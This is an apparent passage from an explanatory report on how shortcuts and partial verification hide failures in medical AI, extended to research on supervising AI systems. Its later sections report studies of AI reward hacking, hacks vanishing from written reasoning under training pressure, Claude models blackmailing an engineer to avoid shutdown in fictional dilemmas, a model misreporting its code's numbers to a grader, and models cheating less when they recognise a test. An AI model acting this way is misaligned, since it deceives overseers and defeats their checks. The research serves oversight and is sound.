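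An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. Both those reports and the study's finding could be true, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment even though it provides no new diagnosis.

### Tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners

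Many former gold miners in Southern Africa have tuberculosis (TB), silicosis (lung scarring from silica dust) or both. The diseases can look alike on an X-ray, but they lead to different treatment and compensation. *The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) describes more than seven years of research on detection software for this group. The best AUC among commercial systems was above 0.98 for distinguishing diseased lungs from normal ones, but only 0.81 for identifying patients with TB alone in a group that included people with silicosis or both diseases.

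A change in the patients can explain this drop without any shortcut. A system that detects lung damage of any kind would rank nearly every TB patient above every healthy person, but it would do no better than chance at separating TB from silicosis. Developers had trained the existing systems on populations where few people had both diseases, so the training data contained few examples of the difference. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in South Africa, several commercial systems also did worse on people over 55 and on people who had had TB before.

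Terespolsky and colleagues also ran about 2,000 miners' X-rays through a publicly available model and plotted its internal features on a two-dimensional t-SNE map. International X-rays with and without TB formed separate groups, but the miners' X-rays formed a single cluster that mixed images with and without TB. The researchers attribute this partly to silicosis and old TB damage. Differences between X-ray machines could also separate the miners' images from the others, and distances on a t-SNE map are only a rough guide to similarity.

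The researchers did find signs of a shortcut, but on NIH X-rays rather than the miners'. Three models had accuracies of 80.14%, 80.22% and 95.46%. In the one example shown for each model, the heat map for the 80.22% model highlighted the nodule, while the heat map for the 95.46% model highlighted a letter "J" in the corner. The miners' X-rays lacked the location labels needed for this comparison. The researchers could have removed the letter to check whether the model relied on it.

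Terespolsky and colleagues conclude that public institutions in the region should develop their own systems from local data. That would address the lack of silicosis cases in the training data. It would not prevent shortcuts by itself, since a model could still rely on the markers and machines particular to local clinics.

### Failures from equipment and infrastructure

A change of equipment can cause an AI system to fail even when the patients stay the same. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested a commercial breast-screening system on past mammograms from the United Kingdom. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines, the share of women the system would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled. Resetting the alarm threshold lowered that share from 47.7% to 13.0%. The system was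 evidently sensitive to how the machine processed the image, but we can't tell from the recall rate alone which feature caused the change.

Some failures originate outside the model. During a breast screening study in Aberdeen, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI system (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of a Google eye-screening programme in Thailand partly to poor image quality and unreliable infrastructure.

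Of these cases, only the sepsis model provides evidence that a shortcut affected performance in routine care, and the shortcut explains only part of the problem. Shortcuts may be more common in products than the few documented cases suggest, because the usual forms of monitoring detect them poorly.

### What monitoring misses when only flagged patients get a biopsy

A hospital can notice a tripled recall rate within days because it can count alarms without knowing the diagnoses. But a model that detects chest drains rather than disease would produce a steady number of alarms. To find its errors, the hospital has to learn which patients were ill, which may take years or be possible for only some of them.

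Suppose a model screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and only the people it flags get a biopsy. The counts are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with biopsy | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 20 (unknown to the hospital) | 9,480 (unknown to the hospital) | 9,500 |

The hospital can calculate the model's *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, as 80 out of 500, or 16%. It can't calculate *sensitivity*, the share of cancers the model finds. If the model missed 20 cancers, its sensitivity would be 80%, and if it missed 320, its sensitivity would be 20%, but the biopsy results would be the same in both cases. Statisticians call this *partial verification*.

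Partial verification, in which only a model's alarms are checked, can hide a shortcut almost completely. If a model detects drains instead of the disease they treat, most of its alarms are still correct, so its precision looks good, but no one checks the untreated patients it misses.

The hospital can fix this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged people. If it checks 1,900 of the 9,500, it will find four of the 20 missed cancers on average. Each person in the sample represents five unflagged people, so the estimate is 4 × 5 = 20 missed cancers, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

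This raises the number of people checked from 500 to 2,400, and the estimate is still imprecise. Finding four cancers in the sample is compatible with about 5 to 51 missed cancers, or a sensitivity between 61% and 94%. A sample of 300 would more often than not contain no cancer at all. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with up to 95 missed cancers and a sensitivity as low as 46%.

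Stratified sampling, with more checks on unflagged people at high risk, usually finds more missed cancers for the same effort. Doctors can't justify biopsies for thousands of people with no sign of disease, so a hospital would need a less invasive check, such as another scan or a period of follow-up. For collapsed lungs, experts can reread the X-rays, which takes their time but doesn't put patients at risk. The check must be able to catch the cases the model misses, because if a second reader misses the same faint cancers, the hospital will overestimate the model's sensitivity.

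### How treatment changes later labels

Once doctors act on a model's output, that output affects the labels. In the cancer example, the hospital's records would list the 20 missed patients as healthy until their cancers became apparent. If developers tested the model against those records, its measured sensitivity would be 80 out of 80, or 100%. If they retrained the model on those records, it would learn to treat images like those of the 20 missed patients as normal.

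Successful treatment causes the opposite error. Suppose a sepsis model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent 40 of those cases, only 60 will be recorded, and the model's measured precision will be 30% instead of 50%. The model will appear worse as doctors prevent more cases. Retraining on these records could also cause a new version to underestimate how serious the warning signs are.

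Alerts can also prompt extra tests that reveal disease doctors would otherwise have missed, which makes the model look better. Kamran and colleagues don't think alerts distorted their results much, because an earlier study at the same hospital found similar performance after leaving out stays in which the model could have sent alerts.

The most reliable way to separate a model's accuracy from its effects is to withhold its output for a random group of patients, whose outcomes show what happens without it. A randomised trial does this on a large scale.

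### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of these approaches. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

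The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found after a negative screening and before the next round, or within two years. Waiting to see whether these cancers appear is a way to check screening results, including those of women who were not recalled. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The numbers of women and cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

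| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group. The whole confidence interval lies below that limit, so AI-supported screening was not substantially worse by this measure. The trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction that ecancer reports, because the confidence interval includes 1.

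The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the trial, in which the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers. Apart from chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that the AI group's screening found earlier or cancers that would never have caused harm. Earlier detection may save lives, but detecting harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

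### Whether a successful trial makes the mechanism unnecessary

If a trial shows that patients do better with a system, that is a good reason to use it even if nobody knows which features it relies on. Doctors have long used effective drugs without understanding how they work. Any shortcut in Transpara was already operating during MASAI, so the results include its effects on the women in the trial. An audit might find that a model responds to an irrelevant marker, but it couldn't show whether patients would be better off without the model.

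The MASAI result applies to the conditions of the trial, which took place in one country, with one type of mammography device, one AI system and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. The upgrade that tripled recalls in the British data shows how much a change in equipment can matter. The AI software changes as well. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version may well be an improvement, but under MASAI's rules it would change which examinations get a second reader, and the trial didn't test that.

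A trial's average result can also hide harm to a small group. A subgroup of 5% of the women in MASAI's AI group would have had about four interval cancers, too few to show whether the system worked badly for them.

DeGrave argues that understanding how a system reaches its predictions would help regulators judge applications, doctors decide whether to trust it, and developers design better tests. This knowledge is most useful for deciding whether a trial's result still applies. For example, developers who know that a model responds to image contrast have reason to retest it after a scanner upgrade. But audits usually find only some of the cues a model uses, and a trial is better evidence of benefit under the conditions it tested.

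### Requirements in the United States and the European Union

American rules rarely require a trial like MASAI. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues reviewed, 97.1% reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. A manufacturer that shows this doesn't have to run a new prospective trial, and the older device may not have had one either. The older device can even be one that its maker has voluntarily recalled. New types of device go through the De Novo pathway, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Only 24 of the 903 devices took either route.

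After authorisation, manufacturers must report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA. Reporting works best for visible failures. If a model misses a collapsed lung, the doctor may never learn that the software was at fault. The FDA can also approve planned software updates in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose stricter requirements: tests on diverse past data before authorisation, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and a later trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes that matter to patients. A trial of 2,000 is far too small for rare outcomes. At the interval cancer rate in MASAI's standard group, 2,000 women would have between three and four interval cancers.

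In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence before sale and to monitor their devices afterwards. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. The data used to train and test these systems must be sufficiently representative of the people and settings they are meant for, and manufacturers must collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime. These rules could lead manufacturers to test on more hospitals and scanners, but they don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Windecker and colleagues note that the EU has no public list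 of AI devices like the FDA's, so researchers can't easily count how many products on the European market have had external or prospective tests.

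## Experiments on supervising AI systems when answers are costly to check

A hospital that waits two years will learn about many of the cancers its software missed. People who supervise AI systems often get no such feedback, because nobody may ever work out whether a long program, a research summary or a piece of advice was sound. They must use a small set of tasks with answers they trust to judge how a model will behave on all the others.

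Two models can agree on every trusted answer and still act differently elsewhere. If they give the same answers on 100 randomly chosen tasks, then by the rule of three they could still disagree on up to about 3% of similar tasks, and the rule gives no limit for other kinds of tasks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. In one of its examples, two models earn the same reward on a benchmark, one by solving the task and the other by reading the tests that will grade its work. Earning a reward without doing the task is called *reward hacking*, and like shortcut learning, it can produce a good score without achieving the score's purpose.

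### Weak-to-strong training

If correct labels are scarce, developers can use a larger number of cheap labels and accept that some are wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small language model standing in for a human supervisor. The small model labelled the training examples, and a larger model learned from those labels. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could calculate

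gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, its student 80%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the supervisor's student has recovered half the gap between the other two. In the experiments, the students usually did better than their supervisors but worse than models trained on correct labels.

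Later theory explains when a student can outdo its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor,

where the same measure of distance between predictions defines all three quantities. With a supervisor's error of 0.30 and a disagreement of 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a disagreement of zero, so the formula promises no improvement. The analysis also finds that the supervisor must generalize well and be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Training must also stop before the student starts to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

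The supervisor's accuracy matters less here than the pattern of its mistakes. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel 55 of the 1,000 X-rays in the earlier invented table, so both are 94.5% accurate. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes them because it labels every image by the hospital's marker.

| Rule the student could learn | Labels it matches, random mistakes | Labels it matches, marker-following supervisor |
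|---|---|---|
| Perfect reading of the lungs | 945 | 945 |
| Marker | about 896 | 1,000 |

The student that fits its labels best learns to read lungs when the first supervisor provides the labels and markers when the second does. The dataset had 55 conflicting cases, but the second supervisor's labels make the confounding complete, and more labels from the same supervisor would not change that. Stopping training early may not help either. A network usually learns a general rule before it memorises random mistakes, but it also tends to learn a strong cue early.

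### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

When the labels favour a shortcut, a supervisor can add information by looking inside the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession were completely confounded.

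The SHIFT method relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can name.

1. Train the classifier on the confounded data.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output.
3. Have a person look at text that activates each influential feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
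4. Switch off the irrelevant features.

Removing these features improved the classifier's generalization, and the person didn't need any biographies of male nurses. Someone who sees that a feature responds to "she" and "her" already knows that it shouldn't decide a person's profession, and can use that knowledge in place of the conflicting cases missing from the data.

The reviewer can judge only the features in the dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied the same analysis to a profession classifier built on a small language model, Pythia-70M. The resulting diagrams include *error terms*, which represent the part of the model's activity that the features fail to reconstruct. Some of these terms affected the classifier's output, so gender could still influence it even after a reviewer switched off every feature related to gender. The explanation methods tested with planted cues had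 a similar weakness, since they rarely revealed a blurred background.

### AI agents reviewing a chest X-ray model

Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried the same idea on collapsed lungs and chest drains, with an AI agent as the reviewer. Instead of switching features off after training, they penalised the model during training for relying on them. Let v be the direction in which the model's internal activity changes when the cue is present. The simplest version of their method minimises

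task loss + λ × average of (change in output per unit of movement along v)².

The four-point example shows why this can work without conflicting cases. Under complete confounding, it gave the core weight a and the cue weight b equal values that add up to 1. The penalty adds λb² to the quantity being minimised, which changes them to

a = (1 + λ) / (2 + λ) and b = 1 / (2 + λ).

With λ = 8, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so a conflicting case scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and is classified correctly. Even a small λ breaks the tie, provided someone has supplied the right direction v.

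Fel and colleagues first tested the penalty on 2,066 bird pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They estimated v from 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds, without using the birds' labels. When they retrained the whole network, accuracy in the worst group was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties.

The penalty failed when the researchers kept v fixed throughout training, because the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating v every 50 steps countered this and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

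For the X-ray experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder. The training set contained 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 with neither. A sparse autoencoder divided the encoder's activity into 12,288 features, and they kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each feature and score it from 0 to 10, without showing the model any drain labels.

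Twenty-four features scored at least 8 with a prompt about whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. A more general prompt, about whether a feature was a spurious cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung, selected 38 features. These included drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. The second prompt is closer to the problem of a cue nobody suspects, because it did not mention drains.

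The ordinary classifier classified 33.3% of the worst group correctly. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty based on the agent's choices did at least as well. The directions derived from the agent's features also contained about 98% of the length of the drain direction calculated from real drain labels, so the agent had evidently found the drain.

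It is less clear that the method solves complete confounding. To turn the chosen features into directions, Fel and colleagues compared how strongly the features responded across 600 X-rays, 150 for each combination of disease and drain. Half of those images were conflicting cases, and assembling the set required drain labels. In the original training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, so comparing those patients with one another would have revealed little about drains. The researchers also used 100 patients with known drain status to choose their settings. A hospital with all these images could train on balanced data instead.

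The results are also imprecise because each test group had only 25 patients. The 56.0% figure is about 14 patients, with a 95% interval of 37% to 73%, and guessing would get about half of each group right. The experiment is good evidence that an AI agent can pick out a drain among 120 features, which would otherwise take an expert's time, but weak evidence that the corrected model can diagnose collapsed lungs in the patients who matter most.

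### What a probe for dishonesty detects

Supervisors of language models would like to detect dishonesty directly, by training a probe on honest and dishonest answers. Labelling these answers takes a lot of work if somebody has to establish what the model knew, so the labelled sets are often small. Suppose a developer collects 50 honest answers and obtains 50 dishonest ones by instructing the model to lie. A probe can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the instruction. If most of the lies are about geography and most of the honest answers are about medicine, it can detect the topic instead.

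A linear probe's fit to its training examples is almost no evidence that it detects honesty. If the model's activity at one layer consists of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate 100 examples perfectly, even if the developer assigns the labels at random. The developer has to test the probe on answers where topic, wording and instruction aren't correlated with honesty.

A probe for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user against the facts, shows how this can go wrong. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open language model that became more sycophantic during a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured how often the model changed its answers to factual multiple-choice questions when a user challenged them. Their probe was the difference between the model's average activity on sycophantic replies and on other replies, and it had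 an AUC of 0.981 at the start of the training stage.

The probe did much worse at finding the source of the problem in the training data. Removing 30,000 pairs it flagged reduced sycophancy only slightly. When an AI model described the text that most activated the probe, it mostly reported formatting, standard phrases and the boundaries between passages. It mentioned agreement only for the first eight layers, where the probe was responding to the opening words of the replies used to build it. Even on replies that an AI judge had called sycophantic, the probe's activations looked much like those of a random direction.

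The probe may have failed to find sycophantic replies partly because there were so few. The judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training replies, and more often in the rejected ones. Most of the preferred replies came from a large model and most of the rejected ones from a small model. The large model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and the researchers suspect that training on the contrast between them passed this on, although individual replies didn't show it. The probe's high AUC would still have given a supervisor false confidence in the replies it flagged.

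The same direction worked well as a training penalty. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving most of the benefits of the training stage. So a direction can influence what a model does without being a reliable detector in new text. Conversely, the bird experiment showed that a direction trained for detection may not make the best penalty. With a frozen encoder, penalising the difference between average activity on the two backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a probe trained to detect the background. This is because the best direction for detecting a cue can differ from the one along which the cue changes the model's activity.

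Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. To check whether such a probe uses the type of task as a shortcut, researchers would need to test it on both honest solutions to tasks that invite hacking and hacks in tasks that look ordinary.

### Training that affects written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of reward hacking. This takes less effort than checking the solution itself, but it works only if the hack appears in the reasoning. Google analysed a training run that acted directly on the written reasoning and found that this check became weaker as training went on.

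Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would fall from 888 to about 801. A supervisor who counted only mentioned hacks would conclude that hacking had fallen by 10%.

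Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that second run, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first. The first run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger runs. The result is still a reason not to train on the same sign that supervisors use to detect hacking. Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they used a probe to discourage reward hacking. If training could also alter the internal activity that the probe measured, hacking fell but the original probe became much worse at detecting it. A new linear probe, fitted after training, could still detect the hacking.

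### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers can also train directly on the behaviour they want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic after finding that earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

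The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept responses in which the model resisted the temptation. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these, then on versions where the responses also gave ethical reasons. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
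| Test-like cases, resisting the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data achieved the same result with about 1/28 as much text. Training on test-like cases also did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of those audits.

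In the terms used for hospitals, training on the test-like data improved results on the internal test but not on the external one. On the test-like scenarios, a model that had learned only to resist one kind of bait would give the same answers as a model that had learned why to resist it. The audits included situations where their answers would differ. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test is risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem.

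Label quality made a large difference. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no training. Rewriting the scenarios mattered much less, as the rate was 2% without it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These texts didn't resemble the tests, so the model can't have improved by learning what the tests look like.

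Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their best methods work. The datasets differ in several ways at once, and the audits cover a finite list of problems. Their comparison of released models is even weaker evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ in many ways besides Sonnet's training on test-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

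### Where the comparison with medicine holds

Conflicting cases are as informative for a language model as for an X-ray network, and supervisors can find them by changing one detail. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the name was not Claude. Its good behaviour in that test depended partly on the name, which should make no difference, much as the melanoma network's answers depended on surgical ink. Researchers could measure both effects without knowing the correct answer for each case.

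In both fields, supervisors and models can also share mistakes, as when a network learns from reports that leave out findings. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training responses with a *preference model*, a network that scores how good a reply is, than when they used an AI judge told specifically what to look for. They think the preference model, like Claude, had a poor sense of the right behaviour in these situations. A second opinion from a similar model is therefore less useful than its accuracy on ordinary cases suggests.

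A human supervisor who relies on a model's own account of its work can adopt the model's mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes reading several transcripts in which a grading program had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault, but closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had reported.

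Reviewing only flagged items causes the same blind spot as giving biopsies only to flagged patients. In Google's training run, a supervisor who investigated only openly discussed hacks would have missed 36.4% of all hacks by the end. In both medicine and AI supervision, the remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. If 1% of unflagged solutions contain a hack, a supervisor would need to check 299 of them to be fairly sure of finding one. At an hour each, that would take more than seven weeks of full-time work. But checking a program doesn't put a healthy person through a biopsy, so AI supervisors can take random samples that doctors could not justify.

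### Where the comparison weakens

Later events can settle some diagnoses, as interval cancers did in the MASAI trial. They can also expose some AI errors, such as when a program crashes or a forecast proves wrong, but they can't establish whether a model gave good advice about an ethical dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues had to use the constitution and the judgment of other models as their standard. If that standard contains the same mistake as the model under test, later events won't reveal it.

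To study how to supervise AI when answers are costly to check, researchers use tasks whose answers they already know. Fel and colleagues could measure sycophancy because they used factual questions, and Burns and colleagues could score their student models because they had the correct labels. Whether the results carry over to tasks without known answers depends, among other things, on whether a small model's mistakes resemble those of a person attempting a task beyond their ability.

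A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one scenario that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The findings come from a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the effect is general, an audit that models can recognise as a test could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

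X-ray networks can also recognise where an image came from, which changes their scores. But a hospital can usually correct for this by testing the network on its own patients, because a stored X-ray is the same input in a test as it was in the clinic. A test of a language model that acts over many steps has to imitate the files, tools and people the model would deal with in real use, and any flaw in the imitation can help the model recognise the test. Checking a random sample of real work avoids this problem but brings back the difficulty of establishing the correct answers.

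New test cases, on the other hand, are far easier to produce than in medicine. Finding 62 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain could take 24,800 labelled X-rays, whereas a developer who suspects that an AI system relies on a particular cue can use a model to write thousands of scenarios without it. This largely removes the statistical limits that dominate medical audits. If a model passes all of 10,000 random scenarios, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03%.

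That figure applies only to scenarios from the same generator, which may share a style or a kind of plot, much as X-rays from one hospital share a marker. Someone also still has to think of the situations worth including. Claude Opus 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the tests of fictional dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say they still can't rule out situations in which the model would take harmful action.
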